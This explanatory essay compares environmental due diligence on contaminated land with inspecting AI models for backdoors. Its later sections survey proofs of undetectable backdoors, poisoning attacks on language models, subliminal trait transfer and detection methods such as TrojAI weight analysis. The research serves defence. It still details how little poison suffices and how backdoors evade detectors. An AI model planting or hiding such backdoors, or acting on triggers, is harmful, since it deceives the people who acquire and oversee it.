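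In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld the decision because Ashley had not taken appropriate care. The South Carolina Law Review's *PCS Nitrogen Inc. v. Ashley II of Charleston LLC* reports that Ashley's own expert had conceded that the company should have filled the sumps a year earlier. This was the first time a federal appeals court had considered the 2002 protection, according to *PCS Nitrogen secures first-impression ruling in CERCLA appeal* (2013) by Jones Day, the winning side's law firm.

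Ashley argued that such a strict standard would discourage companies from redeveloping contaminated land. Taft's *Bona Fide Prospective Purchaser Defense Rejected By Fourth Circuit* explains that the appeals court still required a buyer to prove all eight conditions. Edwards shares Ashley's worry and objects that a buyer can hardly prove that nothing has leaked. This is a good objection, but it does little to excuse Ashley's handling of the sumps, which its inspector had flagged before the purchase. Edwards also cites a 2010 case in which a buyer promptly dug out underground tanks and kept its protection.

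More recent cases have depended on the quality of the Phase I report itself. *Recent Court Decisions Demonstrate that a Non-Compliant Phase I ESA May Jeopardize* (Randle, 2022) describes three rulings from 2021. In *Von Duprin v. Major Holdings*, a buyer lost its protection at one property because the report left out required declarations of the inspectors' qualifications. At another property, the buyer had been a tenant for several years and commissioned the Phase I only when it bought the land. The courts held that this was too late because the buyer had needed to inquire before its lease began.

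In *TC Rich v. Shaikh*, the inspector had not searched the land records for earlier uses of hazardous substances. The court found that the owner had reasonably relied on the inspector's report and allowed the innocent-purchaser defence to go forward. In the third case, *United States v. Godley*, a town could not use that defence because it had known about the contamination when it bought the land. Randle suggests that the town might have qualified as a bona fide prospective purchaser if it had made a proper inquiry.

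In *Von Duprin*, a buyer lost its protection over a missing declaration, which reveals almost nothing about the ground. Oddly, the owner's defence in *TC Rich* survived at that stage despite a missing search of the land records, an omission that could easily hide a former chemical works. The 2011 audit found faulty declarations of the same kind as in *Von Duprin* in 16 of those 35 reports, a finding that seems less pedantic in light of that case.

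### Chemicals outside the standard

An inspector can follow the standard exactly and still miss a hazard that the standard leaves out. PFAS are long-lasting chemicals found in firefighting foam. The 2021 edition of E1527 did not require a Phase I to cover them, as Randle notes. At the time, they were not hazardous substances under CERCLA. An inspector assessing a former airfield in 2022 could have ignored decades of firefighting drills with foam and still delivered a compliant report.

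Civins and Herskowitz (2023), in *Phase 1 Environmental Investigations*, warned buyers about this gap while EPA was considering whether to designate two of the chemicals, PFOA and PFOS. EPA did so in 2024, which extended CERCLA's owner liability to both chemicals and added them to the inquiry a buyer must make. Industry groups challenged the rule in court. Phillips (2026), in *Common Phase I Issues*, still treats the designation as in place, but buyers should check its current status.

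Designation has not produced a consistent practice. Phillips, an environmental lawyer, says that some Phase I reports don't mention PFOA and PFOS at all, some record a significant data gap, and others list a recognized environmental condition. The same piece of land could therefore get a clean report from one consultant and a recommendation to drill from another. Recording a significant data gap doesn't help a buyer much, because under the 2021 standard it means the inspector cannot say whether there is a recognized condition without more information.

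The buyer of the airfield may keep its legal protection, since Feeney held that courts should judge an inquiry by the standards at the time of purchase. But it still has to deal with the chemicals in the ground.

The share of sites over a regulatory limit rose in each of the consultancies' three surveys, in 2012, 2015 and 2023. Peacock and colleagues think this is probably because crews sampled more often for soil gas, the vapour in the spaces between soil particles. They add that many states had tightened their soil gas limits. A site that passed in 2012 on soil and groundwater samples might therefore have failed in 2023 without having become dirtier.

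### Does the standard reward paperwork?

Critics say the system encourages buyers to collect a document. Most buyers and lenders can compare prices but cannot tell a careful Phase I from a careless one. Neal (2011), writing in the mailing-list discussion of the audit (*EPA's Inspector General reviews All Appropriate Inquiries reports*), said that some consultancies win business by cutting cost and quality, while many others do Phase I work only reluctantly and for selected clients. Reinhart complains of buyers who order the bare minimum to satisfy a lender.

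A buyer can have the soil inspected well and still fail the legal test because the paperwork is incomplete. *Buyer Beware*, from the ABA Section of Real Property, Trust & Estate Law, warns that most contracts for a Phase I leave out the search for cleanup liens and land-use restrictions, which the buyer must then arrange separately.

The main reply is that the system got people to inspect at all, and mediocre inspections of nearly every commercial property may well find more contamination than excellent inspections of a few. According to the evidence in the Woburn case, buyers, lenders and title insurers did not make or require assessments there until mid-1983. Civins and Herskowitz now call the ASTM standard the property industry's "gold standard", and say that many lenders routinely order a Phase I even though a 1996 law protects them separately.

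This reply is persuasive, though the written standard is probably only partly responsible. Assessments became common in Woburn a few months after Massachusetts passed its own cleanup law, three years before Congress created the innocent-purchaser defence and a decade before ASTM published E1527. Full assessments were already the norm when EPA issued its own rule in 2005. Fear of liability seems to have led buyers to inspect, and the standard then determined what the inspections included.

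The critics have a stronger case about quality. A consultant who misses a buried tank may not hear of it for years, if ever, and neither will later clients comparing quotes. Area Development's *A "Clean" Phase I Environmental Assessment of Industrial Sites* advises industrial buyers to consider environmental insurance even when a Phase I or Phase II has come back clean. Insurers pay for some of what inspectors miss, so their claims records might be the best place to start looking for how often inspectors miss hazards.

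## What theory says no inspection can guarantee

An inspector who suspects a backdoor could enter text at random until something sets it off. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the trigger is three of them in a row, there are 32,000³ possible triggers, or about 3.3 × 10¹³. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about a thousand years. An inspector who stopped after a week would have about a 1 in 54,000 chance of finding the trigger.

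Faster computers help only a little, because each extra token in a trigger multiplies the number of possible triggers by 32,000. A computer that ran a billion tests a second could try every three-token trigger in about nine hours, but would need 33 years to try every four-token trigger.

This calculation assumes that an input close to the trigger has no effect. In practice, many triggers are less exact, which makes them easier to find. Leaked solvent is easier to find for a similar reason. It spreads through the ground, so a crew that drills a few metres from the leak may still detect it.

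Since 2022, theorists have proved that for some backdoors no test works better than guessing, or at least none that anyone could run in a reasonable time, even if the inspector has the model's weights.

### Undetectability as a game

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an imagined bank that hires a company to train a model for loan decisions. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it kept out of the training data. But the company has a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants. The altered applications are so rare among ordinary ones that the bank's accuracy check will almost certainly miss them.

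The definition of an undetectable backdoor amounts to a game. An honest supplier trains a model by an agreed method, and a dishonest one uses a modified method that also produces a key. The inspector receives a model from one of them, without knowing which, and has to decide whether it has a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspector can do noticeably better than guessing. In terms of the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f, this means that

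|d − f| < 1/n^c

for every fixed power c, once n is large enough. Here n is a security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and an inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

An inspector in this game can still flag 90% of the backdoored models, but only by flagging about 90% of the clean ones too. If the detection rate d equals the false-positive rate f, a flagged model is no more likely to have a backdoor than any other, so the acquirer learns nothing from the inspection.

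Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can backdoor any model so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. A customer with black-box access, who can only send requests to the model, therefore cannot rule out a backdoor by testing. An acquirer with the weights still could not find an input that triggers the backdoor, but it might notice that the model contains something it should not, because this construction is not designed to hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights.

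The white-box theorem is more alarming but covers much less. It applies to two methods of training simple networks with one hidden layer, both of which start by drawing a large set of random numbers. Even an inspector with all the weights and training data cannot efficiently tell a backdoored network from a clean one. The proof for one method assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. The proof for the other method assumes that nobody can efficiently find a small, tightly connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

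In both cases the dishonest supplier uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank could inspect every training example, and even demand mathematical proof that the supplier carried out each step correctly, and still accept a backdoored model because it had not checked where the random numbers came from. An acquirer that relies on training records should therefore also ask about the source of those numbers.

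### Extensions to larger models

Few acquirers would buy a network with one hidden layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to networks trained by any method, provided that the supplier then obfuscates them. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its workings are unreadable. A supplier might have an honest reason for it, such as protecting trade secrets. The paper also covers language models, with the further assumption that the attacker has a suitable way to hide messages in ordinary text.

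Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. The form of obfuscation these constructions need is still far too inefficient for practical use. The inspector in their game also has to tell a backdoored obfuscated network from a clean obfuscated one, whereas a real acquirer could refuse any obfuscated network.

Two papers from May 2026 deal with models closer to those in use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) proved a white-box result for already trained image classifiers, but the clean model in their game has random noise added to its weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for modern networks that defences based on reading the weights failed to stop in experiments, but it does not prove full white-box undetectability. Such a proof would probably require a mathematical description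 of how the weights of trained networks are distributed, which nobody has.

These results all assume that the inspector has limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) drops this assumption for one class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random table that compresses the input, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a set range. If the first layer turns k numbers into m, the gap between d and f is at most about √(m/k) however powerful the inspector's computer is, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. Compressing a million numbers to a hundred would limit the gap to around 0.01.

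Their backdoor also works differently from the bank's. The key lets the supplier turn any input into a very different one that the network treats as almost the same, which could cause a false match in a security system. Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but nobody can feasibly find them without the key. The dishonest supplier's advantage is therefore mainly knowing where one is, and the weights contain almost no sign of that knowledge. Contaminated land has no real equivalent, since the solvent is in the soil whether or not the seller knows about it.

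### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that no feasible inspection can guarantee that an arbitrary model from an untrusted supplier is clean. But they don't show that the backdoors people plant in practice are undetectable. In Bulut's test, where the attacker made no effort to hide, the gap between d and f was 0.83, whereas an undetectable backdoor would have kept it close to zero.

A proof of undetectability also depends on how a clean model is defined. In the game of Choudhary and colleagues, a clean model has noise in its weights. An acquirer that holds the original classifier could compare its weights with those of the supplied model and ask why the supplier had added noise. It could then reject the model for the unexplained change without proving that there was a backdoor, but it would also reject some honest suppliers who add noise for other reasons.

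The known white-box constructions require control over the weights, the random numbers or some other part of how the supplier makes the model. An attacker who can only slip examples into a dataset has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, meaning the responses paired with the inputs. Such a backdoor works only if ordinary training can learn from those labels which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples, drawn in the same way, could run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

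Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the list, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy after training on 10,000 triggers, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule came from a family built to be hard to learn, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

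This result is useful for investigating an incident, when examples of the trigger may be available. It is less useful before a purchase, because the acquirer has no such examples and the theorem is about recovering the rule, not detecting that one exists. Kaneko also tried using an existing search method to obtain examples from the backdoored model. This worked well for triggers of one or two strings, but it needed more examples as the number of strings rose, and most runs failed at ten strings. The search was also given the malicious response to look for, which an acquirer usually would not know.

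Even for poisoning, an inspector cannot rely on one method to detect every attack. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) assumes a detector with the entire training set, perfect knowledge of what clean data looks like, and unlimited computing power. It calculates a minimum size for the training set before any such detector could guarantee an error rate of 10% against every possible attack, even if poisoned examples almost never look like clean ones. For a well-known collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the training set would need at least 10⁹⁴² examples. For a small table of flower measurements, the lower bound is only about ten.

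Much of this depends on whether the attack or the detector is chosen first. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a single backdoor that defeats every efficient inspector. Pichler and colleagues show that every detector has some attack that defeats it, but a different detector might catch that attack easily. They say that detection can work in specific settings, and they advise stating which attacks a method is meant to catch. They also complain that almost all published defences were tested only on backdoored models, where a method that flags everything would do very well, and that no false-positive rate was given.

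Inspectors of models can't count on learning from experience the way inspectors of land can. If consultants keep finding solvent under the floor drains of old dry cleaners, they can publish that and drill there next time, because publishing it won't make the solvent at the next site any harder to find. An attacker who reads how inspectors found one backdoor might hide the next one better.

### Defences that come with proofs

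An acquirer may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that training the model a little more cannot be relied on to do this, because a supplier can build a network whose weights do not change at all under the standard training method. They had more success with adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, which blocks a trigger that makes only small changes to the input, provided that the correct answers vary smoothly. A supplier who knows how much noise the acquirer will use can defeat this defense by designing a trigger that makes larger changes.

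*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a better approach, which is to remove hazards without having to find them, and compares it to handwashing. Its example is a faulty addition program that gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, say 40, and has the program compute 7 + 40, then 5 − 40, then the sum of the two results. Each round uses three calls, so it gives a wrong answer at most about 45% of the time, and the majority answer over many rounds is almost certainly right.

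A malicious supplier can place its errors deliberately, so the method for models needs more care. Suppose the correct answer is close to a linear function of the inputs, such as a weighted sum of an applicant's income, age and debts. The acquirer runs the model on two random points that lie on a straight line with the application in question, and uses the two outputs to estimate the correct answer. It repeats this with new points and takes the median estimate. Each point is individually random, so the supplier can't corrupt the answers there without making the model inaccurate in general, which the acquirer can test.

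The method needs no access to the weights and makes no assumption about the supplier's honesty. However, in the basic version with 50 input variables, the model's answers must be about a thousand times more precise than the corrected ones. The proofs also cover polynomials and some simple yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees, but they depend on the correct answers having that kind of structure. Nobody has shown that correct answers have this structure when the task is writing code or answering questions, so the method is promising for language models but not yet a defence.

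*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the defender judges one input at a time while the model is in use. The attacker chooses an original model, then receives a random trigger, and must produce a backdoored model that gives a different answer on that trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small share ε of inputs. The defender sees either the original model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must say which.

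A defender with unlimited computing power can usually detect whether an input triggers a backdoor by training new models on small samples of the suspect model's own answers. The new models vote on the input, and the defender rejects it if the majority disagrees with the suspect model. If ε, the share of answers the backdoor changes, is one in a million, a sample of about 200,000 answers will usually contain none of the changed ones, so most of the new models learn the original behaviour. The chance of a mistake is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that models of the given type can label in every possible combination of yes and no. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and the same ε, that chance is on the order of one in a thousand. Larger networks generally have a higher VC dimension, so the same protection requires a much smaller ε.

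With realistic computing power, the defence still works for any type of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For decision trees of moderate size, defending can be faster than learning. A tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random, a branch that affects very few of them must contain many questions, so the defender can reject any input that takes unusually many questions to answer.

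Requiring the trigger to be random is a serious restriction, because real attackers choose their own triggers. Christiano and colleagues imposed it because an attacker who chose the trigger could too easily make the backdoor undetectable. Even with this restriction, they proved that no efficient defence exists for general computer circuits of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist. They did not determine whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with far fewer layers.

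## What the training data can reveal

An acquirer who receives the training data with a model can look for the cause of a bad behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Sometimes this is easy. In Bulut's redirect models, at least 4% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so reading 100 at random would give about a 98% chance of seeing one. A short program could check every example for an answer that contacts a server not named in the task.

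Base models are much harder to check, because they train on far more text and an attacker needs to control very little of it.

### How little poison is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, which ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

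The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They took a rise of more than 50 as a sign that the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack.

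Two other experiments gave similar results. In one, a model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch from English to German after the trigger. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

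These are simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more poisoned data. The backdoors planted in base models also did not survive the further training that turns these models into assistants.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens that is 0.00016%, or one token in about 620,000. If ordinary documents average 1,000 tokens, roughly one document in a million is poisoned. An inspector who reads n documents at random, when a share p of them is poisoned, sees at least one poisoned document with probability

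1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An inspector who reads 10,000 randomly chosen documents has about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to read about 3.1 million, which would take one person 26 working years at a minute per document. If a sample of 10,000 contains no poisoned documents, the inspector can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 3 in 10,000 documents are poisoned. This corpus could therefore still contain up to about 78,000 poisoned documents, roughly 300 times as many as the attack needed.

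Reading a sample is therefore nearly useless against this kind of attack. But software can scan every document and would easily find several hundred random tokens in a row. Poison that looks like ordinary text is much harder for software to find.

### Detectors that search the data

Two methods from 2018 look for poisoned examples in the internal activity of a network trained on them. If an attacker adds an odd pixel to some photos of planes and labels them "bird", the network learns to classify those photos as birds because of the pixel. It recognizes real birds by their wings and beaks, so its internal activity should differ between the two groups.

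Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For every image labelled "bird", record the network's internal activity as a list of numbers, R(x).
3. Subtract the average, R̄, and find the direction v along which the results vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², which is high for images far from the average in that direction.
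5. Remove the highest-scoring images, about 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have added. Repeat for the other labels, then train a new network on what remains.

In tests on small colour photos, 250 poisoned images, equal to 5% of one label's images, made the network misclassify around 90% of images with the trigger. A network trained after the removal step had an error rate on such images within 1% of a clean network's.

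This is difficult to repeat on a large corpus, probably because a very small group of poisoned examples has little influence on the direction in which the whole dataset varies most. Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the averages of the clean and poisoned examples are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where ε is the poisoned share and σ limits how widely each group spreads. This guarantee requires a gap of about 11σ when 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about 2,400σ when one in a million is. The method can still work with a smaller gap.

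*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that also starts by training a network on the suspect data. The inspector records the activity of the last hidden layer for each example, groups the examples by the label the network gives them, and splits each group into two clusters. The clusters tend to be similar in size if the group is clean, but one is much smaller if the group is poisoned. To check a suspicious cluster, the inspector can train another network without it. For example, if the images in the cluster are labelled as speed-limit signs but the new network classifies most of them as stop signs, they are probably poisoned. In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, poisoned examples almost always landed in a different cluster from clean ones.

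Spectral signatures soon proved less effective against subtler attacks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and had it flag 135 images per set. In most sets, none of the flagged images were poisoned, even though the researchers had specified which category to search.

Language models pose a more basic problem because most of their training text has no labels to group it by. Researchers have adapted spectral signatures to code models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that poisoning 1% of these models' data could be enough for an attack to succeed every time. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) still calls detecting poisoned samples an open challenge. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers hid 100 poisoned examples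 among 5,040 ordinary ones about mathematics and tried to find them with three anomaly detectors and an AI judge, but most configurations found none.

An inspector does better with access to the models as well as the data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that reads the fine-tuning dataset, then uses what it finds to question the original and fine-tuned models. It detected about half of the malicious fine-tunes, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If 10 fine-tunes in 1,000 were malicious, the agent would catch about 5, miss the other 5, and wrongly flag about 10 harmless ones. A flag is therefore a useful reason to look further, but not proof of tampering. The fine-tuning datasets in these tests are also tiny compared with the corpus used to train a base model.

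### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Some hazards would not be found even by reading every training example carefully. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. They told a teacher to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that mentioned owls and trained a student on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more often than it had before the training.

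According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student model named the teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code. Students of a teacher with harmful tendencies also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

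A content filter misses this because no number in the data means "owl". The trait affects only which numbers the teacher tends to choose. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* that teachers with different preferences diverge on about 10% of tokens. Nobody can spot these tokens without another teacher's output to compare. Cloud told Scientific American, in *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, that even the model that generated the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones carry a trait.

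Cloud's explanation is that training a student to match its teacher in one respect also pulls it closer to the teacher in others. This happens if the two start with very similar weights, and the original study found the effect mainly when both were the same model or came from the same base model. A supplier meets this condition if it fine-tunes a public base model on examples written by someone else's fine-tune of that model.

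Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the researchers had failed to remove every related reference. Later work makes that explanation less likely. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models paraphrased ordinary text without changing its meaning, and student models still picked up their preferences. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to it and by 18.1 when the text contradicted it.

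The effect is fragile, however. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the standard version worked for only one of four models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using an adapter. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions it had seen in training, but in only 13% without any. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect is usually absent after full fine-tuning, though penalties that keep the weights near their original values can bring it back. An acquirer should therefore worry more about adapters, the form in which many fine-tunes arrive.

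Training data can pass on a hidden preference even when the two models don't share a base model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed a liking for a country, religion or politician between models from different companies, using examples that seemed only to teach brief answers. The attack survived all 11 defences applied to the data, including spectral signatures and activation clustering. An AI judge given the target and a description of the attack flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, although similar judges caught every example in a conventional backdoor dataset. The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, which makes detection harder for methods that look for an unusual minority. The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number, so it would be harder to carry out in a huge corpus.

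Someone who has the right tools may still be able to read a hidden trait out of the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the fact that text written under a secret instruction should fit that instruction better than any other. They search for the instruction s that minimises the average of

−log p(y | x, s),

where p is the probability the model gives to response y after prompt x. The search first finds a list of numbers that can stand in for the instruction, then has the model put it into words, keeping the sentences that make the data most probable. In 20 runs on number sequences, 18 of the recovered instructions named the right animal. The method worked even on data from which students had failed to learn the preference, and on randomly chosen data it almost always produced something generic.

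This is the most encouraging result for an acquirer who has the data, but Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to carry a hidden trait. A single instruction may capture only the strongest effect in a dataset, and its wording can include invented details. Tracing a trait to particular examples is less reliable. Weckbecker and colleagues tried three methods on three models, and methods that worked for one combination of model and animal failed for others. To use these methods, an acquirer must also know which trait to trace, and usually does not.

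### Deleted and inherited data

Inspectors often have no training data to search. *ToxScreen* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned models, assumes that the attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples, or that the model is open but its data was never available. It also assumes that the inspector has no clean version of the model for comparison. Inspectors can occasionally extract memorised poisoned examples from the model itself, but not reliably. Even a supplier who hands over a dataset may have removed the bad examples first, and the acquirer has no simple way to tell.

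The poison may also be in a base model that the supplier did not train. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5% with another. It scored about the same as a clean model on ordinary benchmarks. Most of these models trained on far more poison than those of Souly and colleagues, but the attack still worked some of the time when the poison was reduced to about 500,000 tokens. An acquirer who inspected every example from the later training would have found no poison, because it was all in the earlier data.

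A summary of the training data is easier to obtain than the data, but it can't show that the data is clean. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in website comments would reach a training corpus. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. In a simulation, 71.9% of the text they inserted survived extraction from the page, and 5.5% of that passed the usual filters. Multiplying these rates suggests that posted text would reach the corpus from about 0.13% of pages, which is twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, an open training corpus. A summary could accurately state that 97% of Dolma 3's documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without showing whether 250 of them contained a backdoor.

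A good summary can still help an acquirer decide where to look. If it names the base model, the acquirer can find out what others know about that model. If another model wrote some of the examples, the acquirer can test that model for unwanted traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests this may work where filtering fails. The acquirer may also need to look at the data used to train that other model, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) concludes that this data also affects what it passes on. The summary should also state whether outsiders could contribute examples and whether the supplier still has the data. If the data no longer exists, the acquirer has to rely on what it can find in the model.

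## Reading the weights without running the model

An acquirer without the training data may still have the weights. TrojAI, an American intelligence research programme, began studying in 2020 whether software could detect a backdoor from the finished model alone. Its planners were thinking of a buyer who outsources training and must decide whether to trust the delivered model. Reese and colleagues published the programme's final results in January 2026.

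### How TrojAI tested detectors

NIST led the testing. During the programme, the testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest models classified files as malicious or harmless, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights. For each round, NIST published some of the models with labels so that research teams could build detectors, and kept the others secret. The teams submitted finished software, which NIST ran on the secret models with no network connection. This prevented the teams from studying the secret models by hand, since the programme's goal was to develop detectors that work automatically.

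A team could submit about every 12 hours and see its score, so it could raise the score by trial and error without improving its detector much. NIST held back a third set of models to check for this.

NIST first ranked the teams by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor gets a penalty of 2.3, and one that gives it 99.9% gets 6.9, although both would lead the buyer to the same wrong decision. Teams spent much time adjusting their probabilities, so the programme switched to AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

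A detector with a high AUC can still miss many backdoored models when the false-positive rate must be low. For example, if the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches only half of the backdoored models at a false-positive rate of 1%.

False alarms were a problem throughout, because a badly trained model that keeps mistaking one kind of image for another looks much like a backdoored one. The testers therefore made their models as accurate and as hard to fool as they reasonably could. Not all models on the market have been trained this carefully, so the same detectors would probably raise more false alarms on them.

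### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

The teams used two main kinds of method, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis doesn't run the model. It calculates statistics such as the weights' average and spread and the strongest patterns in each table, and a simple classifier then learns from labelled examples which statistics are associated with a backdoor. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards to find an input that would set off the hidden behaviour.

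The table gives AUCs for two forms of weight analysis, and the best result from any other method where the teams reported one.

| Round | Task of the models | Weight statistics | Linear classifier on the weights | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in images | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Recognising images | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Detecting malware | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
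| 14 | Agents trained by trial and error | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Agents trained by trial and error | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Detecting malware | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Detecting malware | 0.72 | – | – |

Most of these scores are high, but the linear classifier's fell from 0.96 in round 10 to 0.52 in round 13, which is close to guessing. The models in both rounds had the same task, but those in round 10 had two designs and were trained on one dataset, while round 13 used more designs and several datasets. ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion tool, had the top score in round 13, at 0.93. Weight analysis seems to work well when the suspect model closely resembles the labelled examples, which an acquirer can rarely count on.

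Weight analysis is much faster than trigger inversion, which has to search each model separately. Computing the weight statistics for all of round 12 took about ten minutes. In round 10, where the limit was ten minutes, existing inversion tools would have needed about 50 hours per model. ODSCAN met the limit because its designers built it specifically for the type of model used in that round.

Weight analysis also produces only a probability, so an acquirer who rejects a delivery on that basis has no trigger to show the supplier. One team suggested using weight analysis to screen many models quickly, then trigger inversion to confirm the suspicious ones, which seems sensible when the acquirer has the resources for both.

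### Scale, transfer and natural backdoors

The report's summary states that weight analysis gets much worse on large models. This is probably because a small network has little spare capacity, so a backdoor requires large changes to a few weights, while a large network can spread the same behaviour over many tiny changes. The chapter on weight analysis gives modest direct evidence for the decline. Accuracy fell as models grew, but the tests used only one dataset and one type of trigger. The team warns that larger models also have more statistics to learn from, which requires more labelled examples, and that designs differ in ways other than size.

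The summary is even bleaker about large language models, calling them a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods obsolete. One team got a perfect AUC in the first language-model round with a method that ran the models. That score is weak evidence against the summary's pessimism, because the test had only 12 models and the triggers were easy to find. For example, a model that had learned the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only "mercury". For a later round, the testers planted subtler behaviour, such as answering a question correctly and then drifting into an advertisement for a made-up product.

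Methods also transferred poorly between types of model. A technique that worked on images often failed on language, and the teams had to do substantial work to adapt it. A detection rate from image classifiers is therefore weak evidence for someone acquiring a language model.

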